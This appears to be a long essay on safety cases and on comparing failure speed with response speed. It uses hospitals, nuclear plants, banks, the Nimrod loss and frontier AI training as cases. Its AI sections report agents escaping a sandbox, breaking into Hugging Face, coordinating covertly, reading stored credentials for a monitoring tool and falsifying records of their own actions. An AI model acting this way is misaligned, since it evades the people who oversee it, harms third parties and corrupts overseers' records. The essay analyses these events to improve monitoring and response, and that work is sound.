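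Cooper's criticism is the harshest. He groups Safety-II with two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance. He argues that their main tenets are untested propositions, with no peer-reviewed evidence to show whether any is valid, and that the movements offer no practical methods of their own for improving safety. Yet regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have adopted them. Cooper also considers the idea of testing a system's limits until something fails circular, because each failure leads to more controls, and so to the rigidity and bureaucracy that the movements complain about.

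Cooper describes his article as a position paper, and parts of it go too far. He outlines FRAM himself, which is a method, although it finds problems and does not fix them. His circularity argument holds only if organisations answer every failure with another rule, but an emergency department that runs short of portable ventilators in a drill can buy more. He was closer to the truth about the evidence, since few studies measure harm and the results of the better ones are weak. Cooper also quotes what amounts to a reply from Hollnagel and a co-author, who present Safety-II as a different way of looking at events and do not claim to have founded a discipline or a practice. That excuses Safety-II from having methods, but a perspective cannot serve as evidence in a safety case.

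Herrera and colleagues, who have worked in resilience engineering for years, presented their doubts about it at the European risk conference ESREL in 2025. They drew on selected literature and their own experience, not a systematic review, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's faults. They write that resilience engineering began as a critique of other approaches, yet its members seldom criticise it, and that it depends heavily on a few prominent figures. Its members advocate looking ahead, but its methods mostly analyse past events. Herrera and colleagues want more solid evidence that the measures it recommends to managers improve the work, and they ask whether "resilience" will become meaningless as each industry adopts its own version. They conclude that in shipping, resilience engineering remains largely an exercise for a limited group of researchers.

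They also report that Hollnagel based the four potentials on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, and that he later suggested adding others, such as the potential to plan and to communicate. A high score on the grid therefore shows strength in four abilities that seemed sensible to Hollnagel, but nobody has established that these four matter most.

### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement between Leveson and the resilience engineers is about terminology. Both sides keep people in systems for their flexibility, look beyond blaming the operator, and accept that accidents can happen without a broken part. Hollnagel writes that proactive safety management requires people to foresee with acceptable certainty what can happen and to have the means to act. Leveson remarks that safety engineers have worked on this principle for at least 100 years. Cooper compared Safety-I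 with the newer movements and also found agreement that people are the solution and that employers should involve them.

Leveson and Hollnagel differ in substance over whether analysts can identify all of a system's hazardous states in advance. Surfing Complexity traces the dispute to a sentence in Leveson's 2020 appendix, where she writes that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from how the parts interact. Hollnagel holds that many systems change before anyone can finish describing them. Leveson answers that if the engineers who designed a system cannot understand it, an operator has even less chance of understanding it in the middle of an emergency, so intractability is a poor reason for relying on operators. Her argument holds for failures that require a grasp of the whole system, but people can sometimes act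 well on a small part of it, as the driver did when he closed the valve without knowing why the gauge was wrong.

Distinguishing hazardous states from their causes resolves part of the dispute. The central hazard of nuclear power reactors has always been a damaged core, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts have kept encountering events that were hard to fit into their models. Leveson's confidence is reasonable for hazardous states, and Hollnagel's doubt is reasonable for their causes. A control that works whatever the cause, such as the wall around the tank, protects even against causes that nobody has listed.

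This does not settle the matter for every system, because analysts can always make a list of states complete by making it broad. Leveson names two hazards for hospitals: patients get treatment that harms them, or they do not get treatment they need. These cover most of what can go wrong in medicine, but no single barrier prevents both, and a precaution against one can cause the other. In such a system, staff have to judge each case, and safety depends on their adaptation however good the analysis is. At the tank, relying on people in this way would be a sign that a barrier was missing.

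An assessor can find out which situation applies by sorting a company's past incidents by what, if anything, the hazard analysis missed. If most incidents reached a listed hazard by an unlisted route, the company needs controls that work whatever the cause. If a listed route got past a listed control, the control was inadequate or people had let it decay, and better adaptation would only hide the problem. Incidents that ended in a state nobody had thought of as dangerous are the strongest support for Hollnagel's position, and their share gives a rough idea of how much the company must leave to people on the spot.

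## Arguing adaptive capacity to a regulator in a safety case

A company that relies on its staff's judgment for part of its safety has to convince a regulator that they will cope. It might write in its safety case that its staff can handle surprises, but no event could prove this wrong, because the company could say of any failure that nobody could have handled it.

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

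A regulator can test a claim that harm will stay below a stated amount in events that take at least a stated time to develop. Suppose an emergency department can look after 15 more patients than usual before its nurses fall behind with hourly checks in the waiting room. It might claim that if patient numbers rise by no more than 10 an hour and 40 in all, nurses will still check everyone waiting at least once an hour for the next eight hours.

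If patient numbers rise by 10 an hour, the department fills its room for 15 more patients in 90 minutes, and its response has to take effect before then. Suppose the nurse in charge needs 15 minutes to notice the rise and 10 to decide what to do, off-duty staff take 45 minutes to arrive, and they need another 10 to take over patients. The response then takes 80 minutes, which leaves a margin of 10. If numbers rose by 20 an hour, the department would reach its limit in 45 minutes, before the off-duty staff arrived, and the claim would not apply.

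On the night of the water-park explosion, patient numbers at Mackay Memorial Hospital rose by about 21 an hour, so the hospital would have received no credit for this claim. An honest safety case would state this limit and describe what else protects patients in a faster surge, such as an agreement to send ambulances elsewhere.

Because the claim limits the speed and size of the event but not its cause, it can cover a coach crash, a closure next door or something nobody has thought of. The cause still matters if it disables the response, as a snowstorm would if it injured people and kept off-duty staff at home. It also matters if it hides the signs, as the lighter solvent did at the paint factory. The safety case should therefore list what the response depends on, including roads, telephones and instruments, and exclude from the claim events that take those away.

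The claim rests on four sub-claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Sub-claim | What the department asserts | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The nurse in charge knows of the rise within 15 minutes | Time stamps from past surges and from unannounced drills | The triage nurse enters patients in batches, so the count runs late |
| Authority to act | That nurse can call in staff without asking anyone | Records of actual calls, including unnecessary ones | A manager reprimanded someone for calling too early |
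| Reserves | Enough staff arrive within 45 minutes to look after 25 more patients for eight hours | Call-out records, including some from the middle of the night | The hospital down the road counts on the same agency nurses |
| Recovery | Staff and supplies are back to normal within a day | Stock and rota records after earlier surges | A second surge comes while the portable ventilators are still in use |

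A regulator should not accept separate tests of four steps as proof that the whole response works. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, all four work together only 81 per cent of the time. Separate tests also miss delays between steps, such as when the nurse calls promptly but the switchboard is busy. Some drills therefore need to run from the first sign of trouble to the return to normal. A good score on Hollnagel's assessment grid cannot replace these drills, because it includes neither response speed nor a limit on harm.

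### How much a record of drills can support

Suppose the department runs 59 independent drills and copes every time. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent, a perfect record would have a probability of 0.95^59, or about 0.048. A higher failure rate would make the record less likely still. The department can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of such events. The same reasoning gives the number of drills for other rates, and for records that include failures:

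| Failure rate to rule out | Drills needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The department has to decide how many failures it will allow before the drills start. If it plans 59 drills, fails one and then carries on to 93, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is below 95 per cent. Dropping the failed drill from the record because "the team has learned from it" is worse, since a team that really has changed how it works has to start the count again.

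Regulators should also be wary of demanding a perfect score. A team that fails only 2 per cent of drills has about a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 without a failure, so the test would reject most such teams. Managers who know this will be tempted to make the drills easier. Allowing two failures in 124 drills supports the same claim and reduces that temptation.

Recording how long each response takes, as well as whether it passes, gives more information for the same effort. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of responses will take no longer than the slowest of 59. If the slowest took 96 minutes, the department would have missed its 90-minute target, but it could still make a weaker claim by lowering the limit from 10 patients an hour to 9, because room for 15 patients lasts 96 minutes at about 9 an hour.

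These figures assume that the drills are independent, but drills in one building are seldom independent. If six shifts each do ten drills, and a tenth of the variation in results lies between shifts, the correction from the hospital trial calculation divides the 60 drills by 1.9. The record is then equivalent to about 32 independent drills and rules out only failure rates above roughly 9 per cent. At one drill a month, 59 drills also take almost five years, and by the end many of the nurses who did the first ones will have left.

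Even a valid 5 per cent limit on the failure rate may be too weak. With two surges a year, it allows one failure every ten years, which a hospital might tolerate for late checks but nobody would tolerate for a reactor core. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 drills without a failure, or about 250 years at one a month, so drills alone can never justify a safety claim about a catastrophic hazard.

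More basically, the result applies only to the kinds of event in the drills. The calculation treats the drills as a random sample of the events that the claim covers, but nobody can draw a random sample of surprises. If one real surge in five were unlike any drill, and staff failed in all of those and in 5 per cent of the rest, they would fail in 24 per cent of surges overall, even with a perfect record in 59 drills.

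An organisation can narrow this gap by letting outsiders write the scenarios, keeping dates and causes secret, and adding real surges to the record, but it cannot close the gap. The safety case should list the kinds of event drilled next to the failure rate, so that nobody later quotes the rate alone.

### Portable equipment at American nuclear plants

Some regulators already require facilities to be able to respond to events beyond those their designers planned for. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for a similar loss of power. Its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned this and a related order into a general rule covering events outside a plant's design basis, the set of conditions that its designers had to show it could withstand.

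The eCFR's current *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires a nuclear plant to assume that a natural event has cut off all its alternating-current power and, at the same time, its normal access to the water or air that carries heat away. Staff must then be able to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pools cool and preserve the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material. They must be able to do this across the whole site and, with outside help, continue indefinitely.

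Like the hospital's claim, this one starts from a condition, regardless of which flood or earthquake caused it. The 2012 order divided the response into three phases, in which staff first rely on installed equipment, then connect portable equipment kept on site, and finally use equipment brought in from elsewhere. Each phase has to last until the next one works. If a plant's batteries last eight hours and its crew needs nine to connect a portable generator, the plan is not valid.

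The rule requires equipment with enough capacity for the job, training for the staff who use it, and a way to read the water level in the plant's fuel pools remotely, all of which inspectors can check. A company may change its arrangements without asking the NRC first, but only after demonstrating that the new arrangements still meet the rule, and it must keep the record.

The rule also has gaps. It requires training but does not mention drills, so a plant could comply without showing how long a night crew takes to connect a pump in bad weather. An earlier draft by NRC staff also required an "integrated response capability" that joined the new strategies to the existing emergency procedures, but the final rule does not. The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, more than three years after it was proposed, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing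 Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

The standard for protecting the equipment is the most troubling part. Plants must reasonably protect it against natural events up to the design basis, but the equipment exists for larger events. A flood that exceeded the design basis could ruin the pumps along with the systems they were meant to replace. An assessor in any industry should ask whether the event that requires the reserve could also destroy it.

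### Impact tolerances at British banks

Britain's financial regulators approached the problem from the side of harm. A bank or insurer has to identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it can accept, measured at least in time. A bank might decide that customers must never go more than 24 hours without being able to pay. According to FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing needed to stay within their tolerances. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, is one of the regulators.)

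The FCA's *Operational resilience* guidance requires firms to keep up-to-date testing plans built on "severe but plausible" scenarios that vary in nature, severity and duration. The rules do not require firms to list every way a service could fail. Firms put the test results into a self-assessment for their governing body, which can pay to fix the weaknesses found.

In March 2026 the FCA published its findings from firms' annual self-assessments. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the better firms had clear, documented methods for choosing services and setting tolerances, and used scenario tests to inform both. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) reports that the testing lacked depth and that firms need to replace theoretical exercises with evidence from real events. *FCA Operational Resilience 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), written for a software vendor, lists incomplete mapping of outside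 suppliers, scenarios that were not severe enough, and self-assessments that firms had not updated since the deadline. Consultancies and vendors have a reason to stress such gaps because they sell help with them, but each fault is plausible in a firm that prepared for a deadline and then moved on.

Incomplete supplier mapping can hide that several organisations depend on the same reserve. Ten banks may each have a sound recovery plan that relies on the same data-centre company, and if that company fails, they will all need its engineers at once.

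A firm also sets its own tolerance and picks its own scenarios, so it can pass by setting a generous tolerance or choosing mild scenarios. Protiviti sensibly advises firms to look for scenarios that would push them past their tolerance. A firm that has passed every test has probably not looked hard enough for them. A bank that can say "we would fail if we lost both data centres for more than 30 hours" has found the limit of its claim.

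A regulator drafting a bounded claim for another industry could combine the NRC's use of the same starting condition for every plant with the FCA's requirement for a time limit. The American rule sets no time for the response, and the British rules let each firm choose the events.

### The Nimrod Review and safety on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

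The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, much as NASA's managers took comfort from earlier landings. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Haddon-Cave Review's verdict that the work had become a "tickbox" exercise.

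*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the entire Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that later caused the fatal accident, still lacked a proper remedy.

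Adaptive capacity is unusually easy to claim in a safety case without demonstrating it, because praise for an experienced workforce takes little effort to write and sounds convincing. The Nimrod crew were presumably skilled, but the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Checking the case against Leveson's three conditions would have exposed this problem, because the crew had no effective action available, whatever they noticed.

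Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where work remains. The emergency department's safety case should therefore state that nobody has tested the call-out list on a public holiday. Haddon-Cave also warned that auditors tend to check the process instead of the substance. He quoted evidence to an earlier rail inquiry about auditors who followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor of adaptive capacity can avoid this by watching a drill before reading the file.

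He proposed short documents, written in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and a new name, "Risk Cases". The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator that the government set up afterwards.

A bounded claim suits this advice because the claim, its four sub-claims, the latest drill results and the known weaknesses fit on two pages. It also makes it easy to tell when the document is out of date. If a third of the night nurses leave or the neighbouring hospital closes, the times in the table no longer hold, and the department has to test them again.

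### Safety cases for training frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) re-examined the foundations of the debate over these safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Habli and Kelly had earlier warned that a diagram of a safety argument can give "an illusion of truth", a remark that Haddon-Cave quoted.

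OpenAI took up the idea after an accident of its own in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped their restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

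*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should invest heavily in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run during training. After a safety analysis, teams should repeatedly attack the sandboxes using snapshots of the models in training, and close any gaps they find. They should also attack every service the model could reach, such as an internet cache, because the July agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages.

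The guidelines call for a live monitoring system that catches a large share of misaligned actions, and for records of what agents did, kept in storage that nobody can later alter. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that the run should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run.

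The automatic pause handles the problem of authority to act well. In a hospital, nothing happens unless someone tired or junior dares to call for help. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the run stops if nobody responds, so if the engineer is asleep, computing time is lost but the problem does not continue.

Detection has weaker support because a "large share" is not a number. The company had been more specific in August. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and that teams should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a likely critical violation is a false alarm. This limits the response to about an hour, but to judge a bounded claim, a regulator would also need limits on how long a concern takes to surface and how much harm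 an agent could do in that hour.

The attacks on the sandboxes are a form of drill and have the same limits. A thousand attempts by one model are far from a thousand independent tests, because the model may overlook the same gap each time. A clean record is also weak evidence that the sandboxes will hold against the next, more capable model. Replaying a past accident is a limited test too. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July escape and reported that the alarm would have come in time, but the engineers already knew what that escape looked like.

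Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, considers the guidelines far better than current practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries about the habit of enumerating risks, which resilience engineers see as the weakness of hazard analysis. He would also count a model's attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion because stopped attempts are precursors, and a company that leaves them out will have fewer to learn from.

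### What changed in late 2026

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identity number, which Control Room checks whenever the job requests model output. Once someone orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused.

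This prevents a safety case from being written and then ignored, since a job cannot run without one. But the software can check only that somebody approved the case, and the Nimrod's safety case was approved too. The quality of the argument depends on who reviews it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its foundation, and an outside regulator has no role in the process.

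Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. According to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability levels. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the level or how to pass.

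### What the law requires after an AI incident

California and the European Union have made some duties binding, but these concern incidents more than response capacity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as signed in September 2025, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

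The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. In 2025, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act set deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to property.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices match both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The limited coverage of internal models matters because the July escape happened in an internal test.

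In both places, the deadline runs from the moment the company learns of the incident, so a company that takes three weeks to notice an escaped agent and reports it the next day has met the deadline. A regulator can still use the reports to check a safety case. If the company claims in its safety case that it will detect incidents within 30 minutes, each report should give both the time the incident began and the time the company noticed it. A few such reports will test the claim better than the company's own drills.

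## Comparing the speed of an AI failure with the speed of the response

Reports to a regulator, however prompt, come after the event. A company that relies on its staff to stop a failure while it is happening has to show that they can do so in time:

*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time to act* < *time until the harm becomes unacceptable*

The emergency department's 80-minute response to a surge is fast enough when patient numbers rise by 10 an hour but too slow when they rise by 20. An assessor cannot judge whether a team's adaptive capacity is sufficient without knowing how fast the failure develops.

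### Defining the intervals

Each interval needs a start and an end that someone can find in the records:

- Detection starts with the first action outside the system's permitted limits. It ends when a signal reaches a person or device able to order a stop. A log entry that nobody reads does not end it.
- Decision runs from that signal to the order to stop.
- Action runs from the order until the last harmful process has stopped, which may be long after staff take their first measure.
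- The time until unacceptable harm starts with the same first action as detection. It ends when the loss crosses a limit that the organisation wrote down beforehand, because a limit chosen afterwards can make any response look fast enough.

The comparison should use a slow response and a fast failure, because a response that is fast enough on average can still be too late in some incidents. For example, if harm becomes unacceptable after 60 minutes, an average response time of 30 minutes is well within the limit. If one response in ten takes 90 minutes, perhaps because it happens at night, the organisation will still respond too late at least one time in ten.

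When the measurement starts matters just as much. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose "detection-to-containment latency" as one of five criteria for judging AI systems in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The measure is useful but, as its name implies, leaves out the time before anyone notices the failure. If people or automatic controls have been compensating for a growing disturbance, as in decompensation, much of the available time may be gone before the first visible sign.

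### Fast failures in financial markets

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the two federal regulators that investigated it, a large trader's computer program began selling futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index at 2:32 p.m. From 2:41 the price of these contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. The exchange's operators had programmed its computer to pause trading when the next trades would move the price too far, and at 2:45:28 it paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise.

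No committee could have detected the fall, agreed on a halt and carried it out in that time. The regulators published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later, so the pause took effect long before anyone understood the cause. The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but no one can test what would have happened without it.

The pause covered only the futures contracts. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier value, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Another rule could halt the whole stock market, but after 2:30 it required a 20 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9 per cent at its lowest.

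Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had more time but used it poorly. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an obsolete program started up again and sent out large numbers of unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that later fined the firm, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the fault at 8:01 a.m. It sent 97 of them, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up. They took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and during that time they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven updated servers. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days.

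The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. If it had decided beforehand that it could bear a loss of $50 million, its staff would have had roughly five minutes to find the cause. They noticed the problem almost immediately after the market opened, so people detected it fast enough. But they had no way to stop all the orders without first working out which program was sending them.

After the flash crash, regulators had introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved sharply within five minutes. These stopped little of Knight's trading, because most of the prices did not move far enough. The firm was losing money on millions of small trades, which a limit on its own position would have detected but a control based on share prices could not. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected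 it to any automatic control. By the end Knight held about $6.65 billion in unintended positions, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 took days, which ought to have made them easier to stop. The times in the table below are in UTC, and most come from OpenAI's technical report on the July attack. The entry for 12 July comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The time on 13 July is from Hugging Face's record, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

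| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage in a shared service, responders open a security incident |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
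| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents, after Hugging Face has cut their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
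| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and obtained another company's internal data about 76 hours later. The alert came about 276 hours after they regained access, and OpenAI then took five and a half hours to decide and start acting. Detection therefore took up about 98 per cent of the response time. If the alert had come on 8 July, the same five and a half hours would have left ample time to act before the agents obtained the data.

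The on-call staff had a signal on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and understood that agents were using a shared service to pass messages. If these earlier signs count as part of the same failure, detection was complete by the definitions above, and most of the next 22 days count as decision time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

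The response to the outage on 5 July was fast by most standards, and it would have counted as a success if measured only up to the repair. Within five and a half hours of opening the incident, OpenAI had taken the affected service offline and started a rebuilt version. But the leaders of the incident response did not understand at the time that agents had been communicating with one another, so they repaired the service and let the evaluations resume the next day. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started.

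Hugging Face did better at detection but still responded too late to protect its most valuable data. It cut the agents off on 13 July, more than two days after they first obtained internal data and after they had copied private source code. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend and that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

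Hugging Face also could not stop the attack at its source, because it did not know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were involved, and in the meantime other agents were breaking into its infrastructure. When one organisation can detect a failure and only another can stop it, the response time includes the time they take to find each other.

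The largest drop in the attack may have been an accident. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. They found no sign that anyone meant to end the attack, so a safety case should not count the drop as a response.

These figures depend heavily on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July from over 1,000 transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope of their work, which left out the company's detection and response. They also did not check OpenAI's report. An outside investigator with access to the alert records could check the detection and response times, which matter most here.

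### How much time an agent leaves

A company cannot know beforehand how quickly an unanticipated failure will become serious, but it can at least use the fastest relevant times from past incidents and drills as a guide. On 11 July the agents shared Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first obtained internal data. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, while responders were still working out what was happening.

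Under OpenAI's later rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have required a pause by about 12:33 that day, well before the secrets were read at 14:43. It would have been too slow for the 26-minute case, even if the alert had come immediately. A response can therefore be fast enough to prevent one kind of loss but too slow for another, so the safety case should specify the loss. The company also has to measure again for each new model, since a more capable one may need less time to cause the same loss.

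Faster alerts help only if teams also respond to them differently. OpenAI claims that its improved monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but a team had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

### The Medicare files

An OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to detect the event, depending on the date in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

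OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, has no entry for 18 June in its list of key events. The list covers a different incident, so the omission is not in itself a fault. But it shows that a thorough reconstruction of one failure may not tell outsiders everything a company's agents have been doing.

If the files held patients' details, a faster response could have limited the consequences, for example by warning the patients sooner. It probably could not have prevented the loss itself, because an agent can copy a file within seconds and copied records cannot be recalled. Only a barrier that is already in place can prevent a harm this quick.

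### When automation slows the people who must step in

Pilots have dealt with misbehaving automation for decades. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to see how automated systems had helped or hindered the crew. They traced how mismatches developed between what the machines were doing, what the crew thought and what was happening to the aircraft. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes their findings and applies them to AI agents. Automation can lengthen every part of the response and shorten the time available for it. The table compares some of the findings with OpenAI's experience in July.

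| Interval | What hindered flight crews | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | One automated system compensated for another and hid its fault, or a flood of alerts buried the important one | Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July |
| Decide | Crews could not tell which person or system had authority over what, and false alerts prompted wrong actions | On-call staff knew about the message board in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not |
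| Act | Automation counteracted or overruled the crew, or handed back control late and abruptly | Staff reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July |
| Time until harm | Automation sped up the situation, or failed in a busy phase of flight | Agents read the 956 secrets before responders began stopping the runs |

Woods concludes that as people delegate more authority to more capable software, its misbehaviour will have larger consequences. He wants designers to test how well people and software agents work together during disruptions, and to give people displays that show what the agents will do next. He also wants agents and people to adapt before they reach saturation. He thinks the industry is on course for "safety and systems engineering malpractice".

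The evidence is narrower than that verdict. Rayo and colleagues studied events in which something had already gone wrong, so their findings cannot show how often automation prevents trouble. Woods lists the ways automation hindered crews but does not say how many events involved each one. Assessors can still use the findings as a list of things to look for.

His displays may also not be enough when there are many agents. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files in some five days, or roughly one every six or seven seconds. Nobody could have followed that as it happened. Hugging Face used AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. That helped it understand the attack, but taking hours to decide whether to stop an attack would be too slow.

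An AI laboratory has one advantage over an aircraft crew in responding to a failure, because it can stop an evaluation and lose little more than computing time. A crew cannot switch off an aeroplane in mid-air, so it has to understand the automation well enough to go on flying. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure have to keep their systems running, so once an agent is helping to run a power grid or a hospital, stopping it is safe only if something else can take over.

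### Stops authorised in advance

Where people are too slow to respond, an organisation can decide before an emergency what will trigger a stop and have a machine carry out the stop. For example, OpenAI has an automatic pause that takes effect when nobody acknowledges an alert.

Such a stop needs more than a switch. The cases suggest four conditions to check:

- The trigger follows the harm itself. Knight's losses grew while the prices of most shares stayed within their limits.
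- The stop reaches everything that can cause the harm. Pausing the futures market in 2010 did not protect individual shares.
- It requires no diagnosis. Knight's staff looked for the faulty program while the orders went out.
- The system being stopped cannot interfere with it. A market has no interest in its circuit breaker, but OpenAI warns that companies should assume its models may attack the controls around them. Among the secrets that agents read on 19 July were credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

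A detection trigger that relies on an agent's own account of what it did is weaker than one that monitors network traffic or spending from outside. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though all the cases they saw were small tests.

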